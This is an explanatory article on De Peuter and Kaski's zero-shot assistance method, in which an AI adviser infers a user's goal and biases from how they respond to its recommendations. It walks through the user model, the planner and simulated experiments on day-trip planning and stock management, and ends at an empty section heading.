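# Zero-shot assistance: Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski on AI that advises instead of automating

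## The problem of helping someone whose goal and biases are unknown

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) asked how an AI system can help someone with a new task when it initially doesn't know what the person wants or how their judgement tends to go wrong. They proposed an assistant that recommends an action at each step and infers the person's goal and biases from what they do next, while the person makes every decision. They call this AI-advised decision-making, or AIAD. Sebastiaan De Peuter was then a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, and Samuel Kaski was a professor there and at the University of Manchester. They presented the paper in February 2023 at AAAI, a large annual AI conference.

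De Peuter and Kaski's first example is an architect, who designs every house for a different client. The architect already knows architecture but has never solved this client's problem before. Designing the house is a *sequential decision problem*, a task made of successive choices, each of which affects the next. For example, putting the staircase in the north corner limits which rooms will still fit.

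The architect can act on a sense of what would make this house good but cannot spell it out, so the goal is tacit. Computer scientists represent a goal by a *reward function*, a rule that scores each step by how well it serves the goal. The architect may also fall short of the goal because of *bias*, which here means any limit or error in reasoning that keeps someone from making the best choices for their own goal. De Peuter and Kaski count limited knowledge and a mistaken understanding of the problem as biases. An architect who will not consider large changes to the first sketch has an anchoring bias. People are seldom aware of their biases, so the architect cannot report the bias to an assistant, just as they cannot describe the goal.

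*Zero-shot assistance* means helping a user within a single task, with no earlier observations of that user's goal or biases. The paper calls the user the "agent", a word that now usually means an AI system. The method is meant for human users, but the paper's experiments use a computer program in place of a person.

The assistant does not start from nothing, however. De Peuter and Kaski write the user's task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for sequential decisions. Its parts are:

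- a set S of possible situations, with the probabilities of starting in each;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′;
- a reward function R_ω(s, a, s′), whose exact shape depends on hidden numbers ω;
- a discount rate γ, at most 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The user tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The assistant knows everything on the list except ω, though it does know which family of reward functions the user's belongs to. A second set of hidden numbers, θ, describes the user's biases, and the assistant knows only the range of values θ could take. A *user model*, which is a formula or program, predicts what a user with goal ω and biases θ will do after given advice. Someone has to specify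 all this before the assistant can work, and De Peuter and Kaski concede that even the family of reward functions may be hard to supply.

The assistant aims to raise the user's total reward relative to the user's effort. The paper measures effort in *interactions*, counting each action the user takes or question the user answers as one.

### Goals that form during the work

The idea came out of research on design tools. De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021), in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, argued that designers find out what they want by designing. Their example is planning a day trip in a foreign city. Few travellers can say in advance how many museums they would enjoy in a day, or whether some shopping in between would let them enjoy one more. They try out a plan, then revise both the plan and their idea of a good one. With most design software, designers have to state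 the goal before the software solves for it, which is when they know least about it. If they state it badly, the software solves the wrong problem. An assistant that works alongside the designer can infer the goal from the designer's choices, and the designer can correct a misunderstanding at once.

The 2023 *AI Magazine* article includes a small demonstration in which a simulated designer planned a trip of at most twelve hours from 100 points of interest. At each step, the assistant recommended adding or removing one of them. Over 200 runs with randomly drawn designers, the assisted designers improved their trips faster than the unassisted ones and ended with significantly better trips. The setup favoured the assistant because every designer matched one of the user models the assistant already had. The demonstration also compared assisted designers only with designers working alone, not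 with a rival method.

De Peuter and colleagues criticize preference learning, which infers a goal from people's choices between options, for assuming that the goal stays fixed while the designer works. But their later AAAI paper also keeps ω fixed for the whole task, so the user has a settled goal, though they cannot describe it. This is a narrower problem than the one in the 2021 article, but still a hard one.

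In Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won’t crush human creativity*, a news item about the research, Kaski calls helping designers one instance of a broader mission to build AI that can "help humans reach their goals, even when they are initially unclear or evolving". In *Modeling needs user modeling*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) also want assistants that help scientists and data analysts "reach even tacit and evolving goals". One of the unsolved difficulties they list is that users change as they learn.

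### Who acts, and what is assumed about the user

Several older approaches also let an AI system help with a goal that nobody has written down. They differ from AIAD in who acts on the task and in what they assume about the user.

| Approach | Who acts on the task | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then automation | The user at first, then the AI system alone | In the classic form, optimal behaviour apart from random slips |
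| Preference learning, then automation | The AI system, after the user has answered questions | Choice of the option with the higher reward, perhaps with random slips |
| Shared autonomy | The AI system, guided by the user's commands | A known way of turning goals into commands |
| Assistance games | Usually both | A known way of turning goals into actions |
| AIAD | The user, with advice | A family of possible biases, from which the assistant infers the user's |

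*Automation* means that the AI system acts on the task directly, in the user's place. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from watching someone act. With the two combined, the system observes the architect for a while, fits a reward function and finishes the house. Apart from the assumption about optimal behaviour, this method has the weakness that efficient behaviour can teach an observer poorly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of making coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently never shows the onlooker where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

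*Preference learning* asks the user questions instead of watching them. The user sees two finished plans, or two possible decisions, and picks one. Each answer carries little information, and De Peuter and colleagues warn that learning a goal of any complexity can take hundreds of questions. With both methods, the assistant also finishes learning before it starts helping. De Peuter and Kaski point out that an assistant that learns while it helps can concentrate on the uncertainties that matter for the decision at hand.

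In shared autonomy, an approach from robotics, the user issues commands and the machine moves. The machine infers the user's goal from the commands and pursues it, so it may depart from the literal command. De Peuter and Kaski therefore class shared autonomy as a form of automation.

Assistance games are the framework closest to AIAD. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, a human and a robot both act and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, making two paperclips earns the most in the first round, 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that expects people simply to do what is best for themselves will infer that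 this person likes paperclips, and if it initially treated all degrees of preference as equally likely, it will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. The best human strategy therefore includes teaching the robot. Making one of each gives up 0.02 in the first round but signals near-indifference, which leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

This works only if the robot is right about the human's strategy. Suppose someone who values paperclips at 0.9 makes one of each out of habit. The robot reads the habit as a message and produces 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also doesn't require the human to be rational. The robot's model of people can then include the habit, but the robot would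 still have to find out that this particular person has it.

De Peuter and Kaski set out to help a user whose goal and biases are both unknown. They name three earlier works as closest to their own: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a 2014 framework by Alan Fern and colleagues, and a 2020 extension by Rohin Shah and colleagues to tasks in which the assistant cannot see everything. According to De Peuter and Kaski, all three infer the user's goal but assume that everything else that determines the user's behaviour, including biases, is known.

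*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) takes the user's way of acting as given and allows it to be far from optimal, but it also describes how to learn it. The assistant starts with a model of a nearly rational user and revises it after each completed task, when it can see which goal the user reached. This learning takes place over repeated tasks, which an architect with only one house to design cannot provide.

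Fern and colleagues also tested their assistants on twelve computer science graduate students. In one game, the players walked through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them, which saved them a little over half of their actions. In another test, with simulated users, the assistant suggested three folders to a user looking for a file, and the user could ignore all three. Advice that the user may refuse therefore already existed before 2022. De Peuter and Kaski added a way to infer an individual's biases, together with the goal, during a single task.

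Later work on assistance games has mostly tried to handle larger problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. The system extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, with a neural network that predicts both the hidden plan and the player's next moves. Human players in a study rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. But the assistant places and breaks blocks itself instead of advising the player, and it was trained with a model of human players that the researchers had fixed beforehand, using recordings of five people. That model can reflect a mixture of stronger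 and weaker players, but it doesn't explicitly estimate what is peculiar to the current player.

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, offer a common vocabulary for all these systems. They treat shared autonomy and assistance games as special cases of one general game between a user and an assistant, restricted by assumptions, such as a known user policy, that make them solvable. They define types of assistance by what each side can do to the task. In *delegation*, the user and the assistant can make some of the same changes. In *modulation*, the user's actions affect the task only through the assistant. In *augmentation*, the assistant can bring the task into states that the user could not reach alone. The assistant's own rule of behaviour changes with experience in *adaptation* and stays fixed in *reactivity*. By these definitions,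 the Minecraft assistant involves delegation, but plain AIAD does not, because its assistant cannot change the task directly. De Peuter and Kaski also tested a hybrid version of AIAD that does involve delegation, because its assistant can make such changes.

### Why goal and bias are hard to separate

Suppose the assistant recommends a pavilion at the far end of the plot and the architect turns it down. Two descriptions fit equally well:

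- The architect wants a compact house and has no bias.
- The architect wants as much daylight as possible, but will not consider changes far from the current plan.

The assistant should drop the pavilion in the first case, but lead up to it with a series of small changes in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that behaviour. More observation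 does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. For any planner p, let the reversed planner −p do with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. A person who competently pursues a goal therefore behaves just like one who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards, and the second description is barely longer. Some absurd explanations are also among the shortest of all, including the one in which the person wants nothing and simply behaves as observed.

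People judge each other's aims and failings, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any machine needs some to make the same inference. Çelikok and colleagues in Kaski's group accept this. They write that a person's goal and limitations cannot in general be inferred together, and recommend informative starting assumptions and carefully designed families of user models.

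AIAD makes its assumptions through the assistant's user model. The theorem allows every conceivable planner, but the assistant considers only those in its model, which rules out the architect who gets everything backwards. The assistant can then use the architect's later choices to distinguish between the two descriptions. An architect who wants daylight will accept a bright room next to the existing plan even if it makes the house less compact, while one who wants a compact house will not. But if the user model doesn't include the architect's real bias, the assistant can only attribute its effects to the goal, another bias or random error.

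## How the assistant chooses its advice

In each round of AIAD, the assistant recommends an action, observes what the user does, revises its beliefs about the user's goal and biases, and plans its next recommendation. It uses the user model to work out what kind of user would have acted as this one did, and to predict how such a user would respond to further advice. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes the same loop, in which the assistant uses each proposal both to help the user and to learn about them.

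Most of the examples below are about planning a day trip, which was the task in the 2021 demonstration and one of the two test tasks in the AAAI paper.

### Predicting the user's response

De Peuter and Kaski propose a general-purpose user model, though their method would work with others. In this model, people accept advice only if they can't think of something better themselves. The user makes at most three choices in a row, as in the trip planner that De Peuter and colleagues described in 2021.

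The user starts by thinking of an action of their own. The probability that they pick action a is

p₁(a) = p(a)·exp(β₁·Q(a)) / Σ_b p(b)·exp(β₁·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the value the user sees in the action, including the rewards they expect to collect afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that they would pick it without considering its value. β₁ sets how closely the choice follows value. At zero, value makes no difference, and as β₁ grows, the user becomes increasingly certain to pick the action they value most. The sum in the denominator, over all available actions b, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Psychologists often model human choice with this rule.

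The user then considers the recommended action a′ and switches to it from their own choice a with probability

p(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂·(Q(a′) − Q(a))))

The number β₂ works like β₁, but De Peuter and Kaski keep the two separate because judging one suggestion is easier than searching through every option. If the task allows doing nothing, the user finally compares the chosen action with that option and may switch to it by the same kind of rule.

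In an invented example where β₂ is 20, the user has a 0.88 probability of accepting advice worth 0.1 more than their own choice, and a 0.12 probability of accepting advice worth 0.1 less. In the day-trip task, 72 minutes at stops that fully match the user's interests are worth 0.1, ignoring costs.

Suppose a user is choosing between a museum worth 0.5 to them, a park worth 0.4 and a market worth 0.3. With β₁ at 2 and no other leaning, they think of the museum first with probability 0.40, the park with 0.33 and the market with 0.27. If the assistant recommends the museum, the probability that they choose it rises to 0.96, so good advice helps this user a great deal. Bad advice does them little harm, because recommending the market raises its probability only from 0.27 to 0.32.

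This depends on β₂ being much larger than β₁. If both were 2, recommending the market would raise its probability from 0.27 to 0.58. In the day-trip task, De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ at ten times β₁. They tuned β₁ so that the simulated users were good enough to benefit from help but still needed it. They did not measure these values in people.

The model accounts for a user's biases by calculating Q on a distorted copy of the task, which represents the task as the user sees it. For a user with an anchoring bias, the copy leaves out the option of adding a stop more than 500 metres from the current route. All users in the day-trip task also look only a few steps ahead and misjudge how a new stop will change the route. The planning software puts the stops in the best order, but users imagine each new stop wherever it would form the widest angle with the existing ones, a visual shortcut that psychologists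 have observed in people solving such puzzles. In the other test task, managing stocks of three products, the user replaces uncertain demand with a single figure, the average plus θ standard deviations. A positive θ makes the user an optimist who tends to produce too much, and a negative θ makes them a pessimist.

In the day-trip task, the assistant is given the user's short foresight and visual shortcut, so it has to infer only whether this user has the anchoring bias.

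### What a response reveals

The assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each possible kind of user, it multiplies the current probability by the probability that such a user would have responded as this one did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that half of all users have the anchoring bias, and that the assistant recommends a stop 800 metres from the route. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the assistant knows the user's own first choice and knows that the distant stop is worth 0.1 more to them. With β₂ at 20, an unbiased user would reject the advice with probability 0.12, while a biased user would always reject it. One rejection therefore raises the probability of bias from 0.50 to

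(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89

A second such rejection raises it to about 0.99. A single acceptance would have ruled the bias out.

In practice, the assistant doesn't know the user's first choice, so it adds up the probabilities over all the choices the user might have made. It is also unsure about the user's goal. Suppose the distant stop is a gallery, which the user is equally likely to find 0.1 better or 0.1 worse than their own choice. A rejection is then weaker evidence of bias, because the user may not care for galleries. The assistant can then recommend a gallery close to the route, which is also worth 0.1 more or less than the user's own choice, depending on their taste. The table shows the assistant's beliefs, rounded, if the user rejects the distant gallery and accepts the near one.

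| Kind of user | At the start | After rejecting the distant gallery | After also accepting the near one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes galleries, no bias | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Dislikes galleries, no bias | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Likes galleries, has the bias | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Dislikes galleries, has the bias | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The rejection alone raises the probability of bias from 0.50 to 0.67. If the user then accepts the near gallery, the probability rises to 0.83. Biased and unbiased users are equally likely to accept a near stop, but the acceptance makes it less likely that the user's earlier rejection was due to a dislike of galleries.

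With these values of β, the user's responses to advice are also better evidence than the actions they come up with on their own. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another, the user is only 1.2 times as likely to think of the better one first as the worse one. But they are 7.4 times as likely to accept advice worth 0.1 more than their own choice as to reject it.

In the simulations, the assistant inferred users' biases in the day-trip task with 95% accuracy after two interactions. This was easy because each user either had this one known bias or did not. The assistant's model was slightly wrong, however, because it assumed a β₁ of 2 for everyone, and hence a β₂ of 20, while the simulated users' β₂ ranged from 10 to 40. An unbiased user with a β₂ of 10 would reject the distant stop in the first example 27% of the time, so one rejection should raise the probability of bias to 0.79 rather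 than 0.89. De Peuter and Kaski report that this simplification did not affect the quality of the assistance.

### Holding beliefs as weighted guesses

The assistant cannot keep a separate probability for every possible user, so it works with a sample of *particles*. Each particle is a complete guess at the user's goal and biases, weighted by how probable it is. After each response, the assistant multiplies every weight by the probability that such a user would respond that way, then rescales the weights. De Peuter and Kaski used 1,024 particles for the day trip and 2,048 for the stocks.

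This is a small sample for the day trip. A user may or may not be interested in each of 20 topics, which gives more than a million combinations even before accounting for how much the user is willing to pay. The assistant also never replaces its initial particles. The user's exact goal is therefore usually missing from the sample, and the weight shifts to the wrong guesses that best predict the user's behaviour. De Peuter and Kaski saw signs of this late in the task, when the assistant's beliefs showed little uncertainty but large errors. The rival methods they tested had the same problem.

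### Advice as a decision problem

The assistant faces a sequential decision problem too, because each recommendation affects both the state of the trip and what the assistant knows when it makes the next one. De Peuter and Kaski model this problem as a *generalized hidden parameter Markov decision process*, or GHP-MDP. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) introduced this form for tasks in which hidden numbers affect both the results of actions and the rewards. In one example, a robot arm has to carry an unknown weight to an unknown place. The weight affects how the arm moves, and the place affects the reward.

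In AIAD, the hidden numbers are the user's goal ω and biases θ. The assistant's actions are its possible recommendations, and its reward is the user's own reward, which it never observes. The probability that recommendation a′ in situation s leads to situation s′ is

T_ω,θ(s′ | s, a′) = Σ_a π(a | s, a′; θ, ω) · T(s′ | s, a)

The term π(a | s, a′; θ, ω) is the user model's probability that the user takes action a after receiving advice a′, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. The formula sums over every action the user might take, so advice can change the situation only through the user's response. In the earlier example, the user adds the museum to the trip with probability 0.96 when the assistant recommends it. The user's goal appears in this formula as well as in the reward, because what people want affects which advice they take. For the direct changes that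 the hybrid version allows, the formula omits the user model.

The best advice can therefore differ from the best action. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate this with a task of at most two moves. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without advice, a novice goes left. Suppose the assistant recommends going right both times, which is the best plan, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α. When they refuse, they go left on the first move and choose at random on the second. On average they earn α² + (1 − α)/2, which is less than 0.5 for any α between 0 and ½. At α = 0.3, they earn 0.44, so the assistant would do better to recommend going left. Dieckow and Murena's user accepts all advice equally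 often, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's user weighs the value of the advice.

If the best stop for an anchored user is 800 metres from the route, the assistant can first recommend a decent stop halfway there. Once the user adds it, the best stop is only 400 metres from the new route, and the user will consider it.

Advice is also valuable for what the response reveals. Suppose that a user loves either art or food, with equal probability, and accepts only stops they enjoy. A café is worth 0.06 to both kinds of user. A gallery is worth 0.1 to the art lover and nothing to the food lover, and the reverse is true of a food market. The assistant has two recommendations left:

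- If it recommends the café, it gains 0.06 but learns nothing. Its second recommendation is then a guess worth 0.05 on average, for a total of 0.11.
- If it recommends a gallery, it gains only 0.05 on average but learns which kind of user it is helping. It can follow with another gallery or a food market, worth 0.1 either way, for a total of 0.15.

The gallery is the better recommendation, although the café would achieve more right away. The assistant learns nothing about the user from advice that every kind of user would respond to in the same way, such as visiting the café.

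The formulation also assumes that the user's way of responding is fixed, so a run of poor suggestions does not make them warier, and that receiving advice carries no penalty. Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. Dieckow and Murena considered users whose willingness to accept suggestions declines. When their assistant could also stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. *More Than Irrational* (2025) subtracts a penalty for each intervention and has the assistant track the user's mental state as it changes during the task.

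### Searching for the best recommendation

An exact solution would have to consider every recommendation, every response and every change of belief that might follow. De Peuter and Kaski instead estimate the value of each recommendation by simulation. Their planner, *Generalized Hidden Parameter Monte Carlo Planning* or GHPMCP, builds a search tree that branches at each possible recommendation and again at each situation that might result. Each simulation goes as follows:

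1. Draw one goal and one set of biases from the current beliefs, and treat them as this user's for the whole simulation.
2. Choose a recommendation to try.
3. Draw a response from the user model and move to the situation that results.
4. Score the step with the reward function of the goal drawn in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the simulation reaches a part of the tree that it has not explored before or a fixed depth.
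6. Update the average score of every recommendation along the path.

In step 2, the planner picks the recommendation with the highest value of

average score + c·√(log N / n)

where N counts the planner's earlier visits to this point in the tree and n counts how often it tried this recommendation there. The added term favours recommendations that the planner has seldom tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. After the last simulation, the assistant gives the user the recommendation with the highest average score. Since the average combines scores from different goals, their reward functions need a common scale. In the day-trip task, the value of a trip always lies between 0 and 1.

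The planner's averages account for what the assistant would learn, even though the planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose 1,000 simulations try recommending a gallery. Half draw an art lover, who accepts with probability 0.88, and half draw someone who accepts with probability 0.12. About 440 art lovers and 60 others will accept, so 88% of the simulations that continue from an acceptance involve an art lover, which is exactly what Bayes' rule would give. The planner therefore finds the follow-up that works best for the people who would have accepted. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this works because the search chooses what to try without using information about which user was drawn.

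The technique comes from *Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning*, or BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) presented in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. BAMCP handles tasks in which the results of actions are uncertain but the reward function is known, so it scores every simulation with the same rewards. According to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), methods in this field commonly hold beliefs only about the results of actions. GHPMCP is for an assistant that doesn't know the user's goal, so it draws a possible goal along with the biases for each simulation and scores the simulation by that goal. Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP approaches the best possible plan, given its starting beliefs, as the number of simulations grows, but De Peuter and Kaski give no such proof for GHPMCP.

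De Peuter and Kaski rejected three simpler planners. The one that Perez and colleagues used ignores what an action would reveal. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible user and plans only for that user, gives erratic results. The method that Fern and colleagues used would not scale to a large number of recommendations, and a day trip with 100 possible stops can have 100 possible recommendations at every step.

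GHPMCP is an approximation. It ran 750,000 simulations and looked two recommendations ahead for the day trip, and ran 500,000 and looked four ahead for the stocks. It assigned zero value to anything later, so on the day trip, information had value only if it improved the next recommendation. Predicting a user's response is slow because the user model has to search through the user's options. To save time, the planner drew its simulated users from a sub-sample of 100 particles for the day trip and 200 for the stocks, and stored predictions for reuse.

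The Minecraft house-building task of Laidlaw and colleagues has far too many possible goals for a fixed sample of guesses to be much use. Their planner also uses tree search, but it takes its beliefs from the neural network, which is trained on many simulated games before the assistant works with a real player.

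## What the simulations showed

Every user in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments was simulated by a copy of the user model with a randomly drawn goal and biases. The researchers could therefore score each outcome by the user's true reward function, which they could not have done with a real person. In each run, every method helped the same simulated user with the same version of the task. Below, "significantly" means p < 0.05 in a paired statistical test of these results.

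They compared plain AIAD and the hybrid version with five alternatives:

- An unassisted user follows the same user model but never considers advice.
- Inverse reinforcement learning followed by automation watches the unassisted user for a set number of steps, infers their goal and biases, and then takes over.
- Preference learning followed by automation asks the user to choose between pairs of complete day trips, picking the pairs that should reveal most, and then plans the trip alone.
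- Partial automation acts for the user by default but can hand back control for a step when it is unsure. The user then acts without advice, and the system learns from what they do.
- An oracle automates the task using the user's true reward function. No real assistant could do this, so it serves only as a benchmark.

Partial automation represents earlier assistance games, which assumed that the user's biases were known. De Peuter and Kaski gave both partial automation and the inverse reinforcement learning system the same ability to infer biases as AIAD. AIAD's lead over these two systems therefore cannot be due to their treating biased behaviour as optimal.

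### Planning a day trip

In each of 75 runs, the user chose from 100 places scattered at random around a city centre. Each place had a visiting time, an admission price and, on average, two of 20 possible topics. Users were interested in six of the topics on average. A trip's score rose with the share of its twelve hours that the user spent at interesting places, and fell the further its total price exceeded what they were willing to pay. Walking used up time without adding to the score. Once a trip exceeded twelve hours, the user could only remove stops. About half of the users had the anchoring bias, so they ignored places more than 500 metres from their current route.

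From 18 interactions onward, users with plain AIAD had significantly better trips than those with any rival method. With the hybrid version, this was true from 8 interactions.

AIAD starts slowly because the trip is empty at first and the assistant can change it only through the user, who adds at most one stop per interaction. An automated planner can fill the whole day without involving the user. De Peuter and Kaski also compared the methods by the number of changes made to the trip, no matter who made them. For this comparison, they let the inverse reinforcement learning system watch the user for 30 steps beforehand, without counting those steps against it. That system led at first, but AIAD overtook it after about ten changes, even though AIAD had to learn about the user along the way.

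The hybrid version adds some stops before it makes its first recommendation, which saves the user effort and helps with the anchoring bias. The assistant can add distant places that a biased user would never consider, and a longer route brings more places within 500 metres. Biased users accepted the hybrid version's first recommendation significantly more often than plain AIAD's. However, the user cannot interrupt the assistant when it makes bad changes.

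To find out whether inferring the anchoring bias was worthwhile, De Peuter and Kaski tested two versions of AIAD that didn't infer it. One assumed that no user had the bias, and the other assumed that every user had it. Both did significantly worse than standard AIAD after 11 interactions. Standard AIAD could usually identify the bias after two interactions, but this made little difference early on, when there were still good places nearby for biased and unbiased users alike.

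In another 50 runs, no user had the anchoring bias, and the assistant knew this. AIAD beat all its rivals after 9 interactions, and the hybrid version had no significant advantage over it. The bias therefore slows AIAD down considerably, since it limits what the assistant can usefully recommend but not what an automated system can do. It also appears to explain much of the hybrid version's lead over plain AIAD in the main experiment.

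### Managing stock

In the other task, the user runs a business, such as a bakery, that sells three products. At each of 50 steps, they decide how much of each product to make, up to twelve units in total, before they know the demand. Each sale earns a profit, unsold goods cost money to store, and running out loses future business because customers go elsewhere. The assistant isn't told how large these profits and costs are for this user, or whether the user is optimistic or pessimistic about demand. De Peuter and Kaski made this bias strong enough that nearly half of the users misjudged demand by more than one standard deviation.

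Mistakes matter more here than on the day trip because every step counts towards the final score and the user cannot start again. De Peuter and Kaski left out preference learning because it would have required the user to answer questions before starting work. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs, with later rewards slightly discounted. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how much of the gap between the unassisted user and the oracle each method closed.

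| Method | Total reward ± standard error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 187.6 ± 7.6 | 100% |
| AIAD | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 97% |
| Hybrid version | 175.0 ± 8.3 | 80% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then automation | 165.6 ± 9.0 | 66% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 ± 8.7 | 62% |
| Unassisted user | 123.7 ± 11.7 | 0% |

AIAD did significantly better than every method except the oracle. Users and demand varied from run to run, so the standard errors are large compared with some of the differences, but the paired test compares methods within the same run. The figure for inverse reinforcement learning is its best result, achieved when it observed the user for ten steps before taking over.

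Partial automation never handed control to the user in this task, so it learned nothing about them. It still closed 62% of the gap, so much of the available improvement came from planning production better than a biased user could. Watching the user for ten steps and then automating raised the share only to 66%, while AIAD closed most of what remained.

But AIAD achieved this by involving the user in all 50 decisions. When De Peuter and Kaski compared rewards at equal numbers of interactions, automating without consulting the user worked best at low user effort. The hybrid version was significantly ahead of all the others from 19 interactions until the 50th, when plain AIAD overtook it. This is partly because plain AIAD needs one interaction for every step, so after 19 interactions it has collected the rewards of only 19 steps, while a system that automates may have finished all 50. Plain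 AIAD therefore suits a user who wants the best result and is willing to make every decision, but not one who mainly wants to save effort.

The hybrid version earned less than plain AIAD overall, which is surprising because it could have given advice at every step and done just as well. The lower score suggests that the assistant sometimes acted directly when it should have given advice, because its beliefs were wrong or its planning was too approximate.

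De Peuter and Kaski also tested versions of AIAD that assumed a fixed bias instead of inferring it. The version that assumed users were unbiased earned 175.5, the pessimistic version 173.3, and the optimistic version 179.9. Standard AIAD earned 185.5, a small but significant improvement. All three versions still earned more on average than the automated rivals. Inferring the bias added about 6 to 12 points, but AIAD led the best automated rival by 20, so something else must explain much of that lead.

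### Why advice did better than automation

On the day trip, AIAD's beliefs about users were less uncertain and more accurate than those of the automated methods, but De Peuter and Kaski considered the differences too small to explain its lead.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of the lead to the effects of the assistant's mistakes. All the methods that had to infer the user's goal made mistakes, partly because they worked from limited samples of possible goals. If AIAD recommends a bad stop, the user normally ignores it and the trip is no worse, but if an automated planner adds the same stop, it stays in the trip. An automated system should also be more cautious when it is unsure of the goal, because nobody will catch its errors, whereas an adviser can risk suggesting something that might be wrong.

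The stock results are consistent with this explanation, because the hybrid version did worse than plain AIAD in a task where users cannot undo mistakes. But De Peuter and Kaski did not test it directly, for example by making the simulated users worse at recognising bad advice and checking whether AIAD's lead shrank.

The simulated users in the day-trip task were good at rejecting bad advice because De Peuter and Kaski had made them much better at judging suggestions than at finding good options. The experiments therefore show how useful advice can be if users reliably reject bad suggestions, but not whether real people do so. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could lead users to follow bad advice, but argue that the assistant could allow for this if its user model included those biases.

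### How the design favoured the assistant

The assistant started with an almost perfect description of the population it would help. De Peuter and Kaski drew the users' goals and biases from the same probability distributions that the assistant used as its starting beliefs, with one small simplification in the day-trip task. An assistant for real people would need another source for this information, and some of it would be wrong.

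De Peuter and Kaski say they did not test the effects of errors in the user model itself, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. The versions of AIAD that assumed a fixed bias come closest to this. They were wrong about many users' biases and still did fairly well, but the rest of their user model was correct. Dieckow and Murena tested a different kind of error in a simulated navigation task. Their assistant's performance dropped most when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions.

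De Peuter and Kaski also chose how much help users needed, by tuning the users' rationality for the day trip and setting a strong bias for the stock task. The gap between assisted and unassisted users therefore depends partly on these choices, and could be much smaller for experts who already plan well.

The comparison between methods was fairer, though not perfectly even. De Peuter and Kaski tuned the planning settings for AIAD by experiment and then used the same settings for partial automation, which might have done better with settings tuned for it. On the day trip, however, the fully automated methods ran a million simulations for each decision and looked three steps ahead, compared with 750,000 simulations and two steps for AIAD.

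Counting interactions is also a crude way to measure effort. Adding one museum and comparing two complete trips each count as one interaction, although the comparison probably takes longer. In the AAAI paper's user model, considering even a complicated recommendation takes no extra effort, as *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, from Kaski's own group, points out. Its experiments used 200 simulated users who found proposals harder to evaluate the further they were from the current situation. When this difficulty was high, an assistant that ignored it and always proposed the most valuable option never got a user to their goal, while one that took it into account succeeded with 51.5% of users. When proposals were easier to evaluate, simpler methods did as well or better. These experiments didn't include AIAD, but they suggest that its results could look worse if judging advice took effort.

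### Computing time and the one-third estimate

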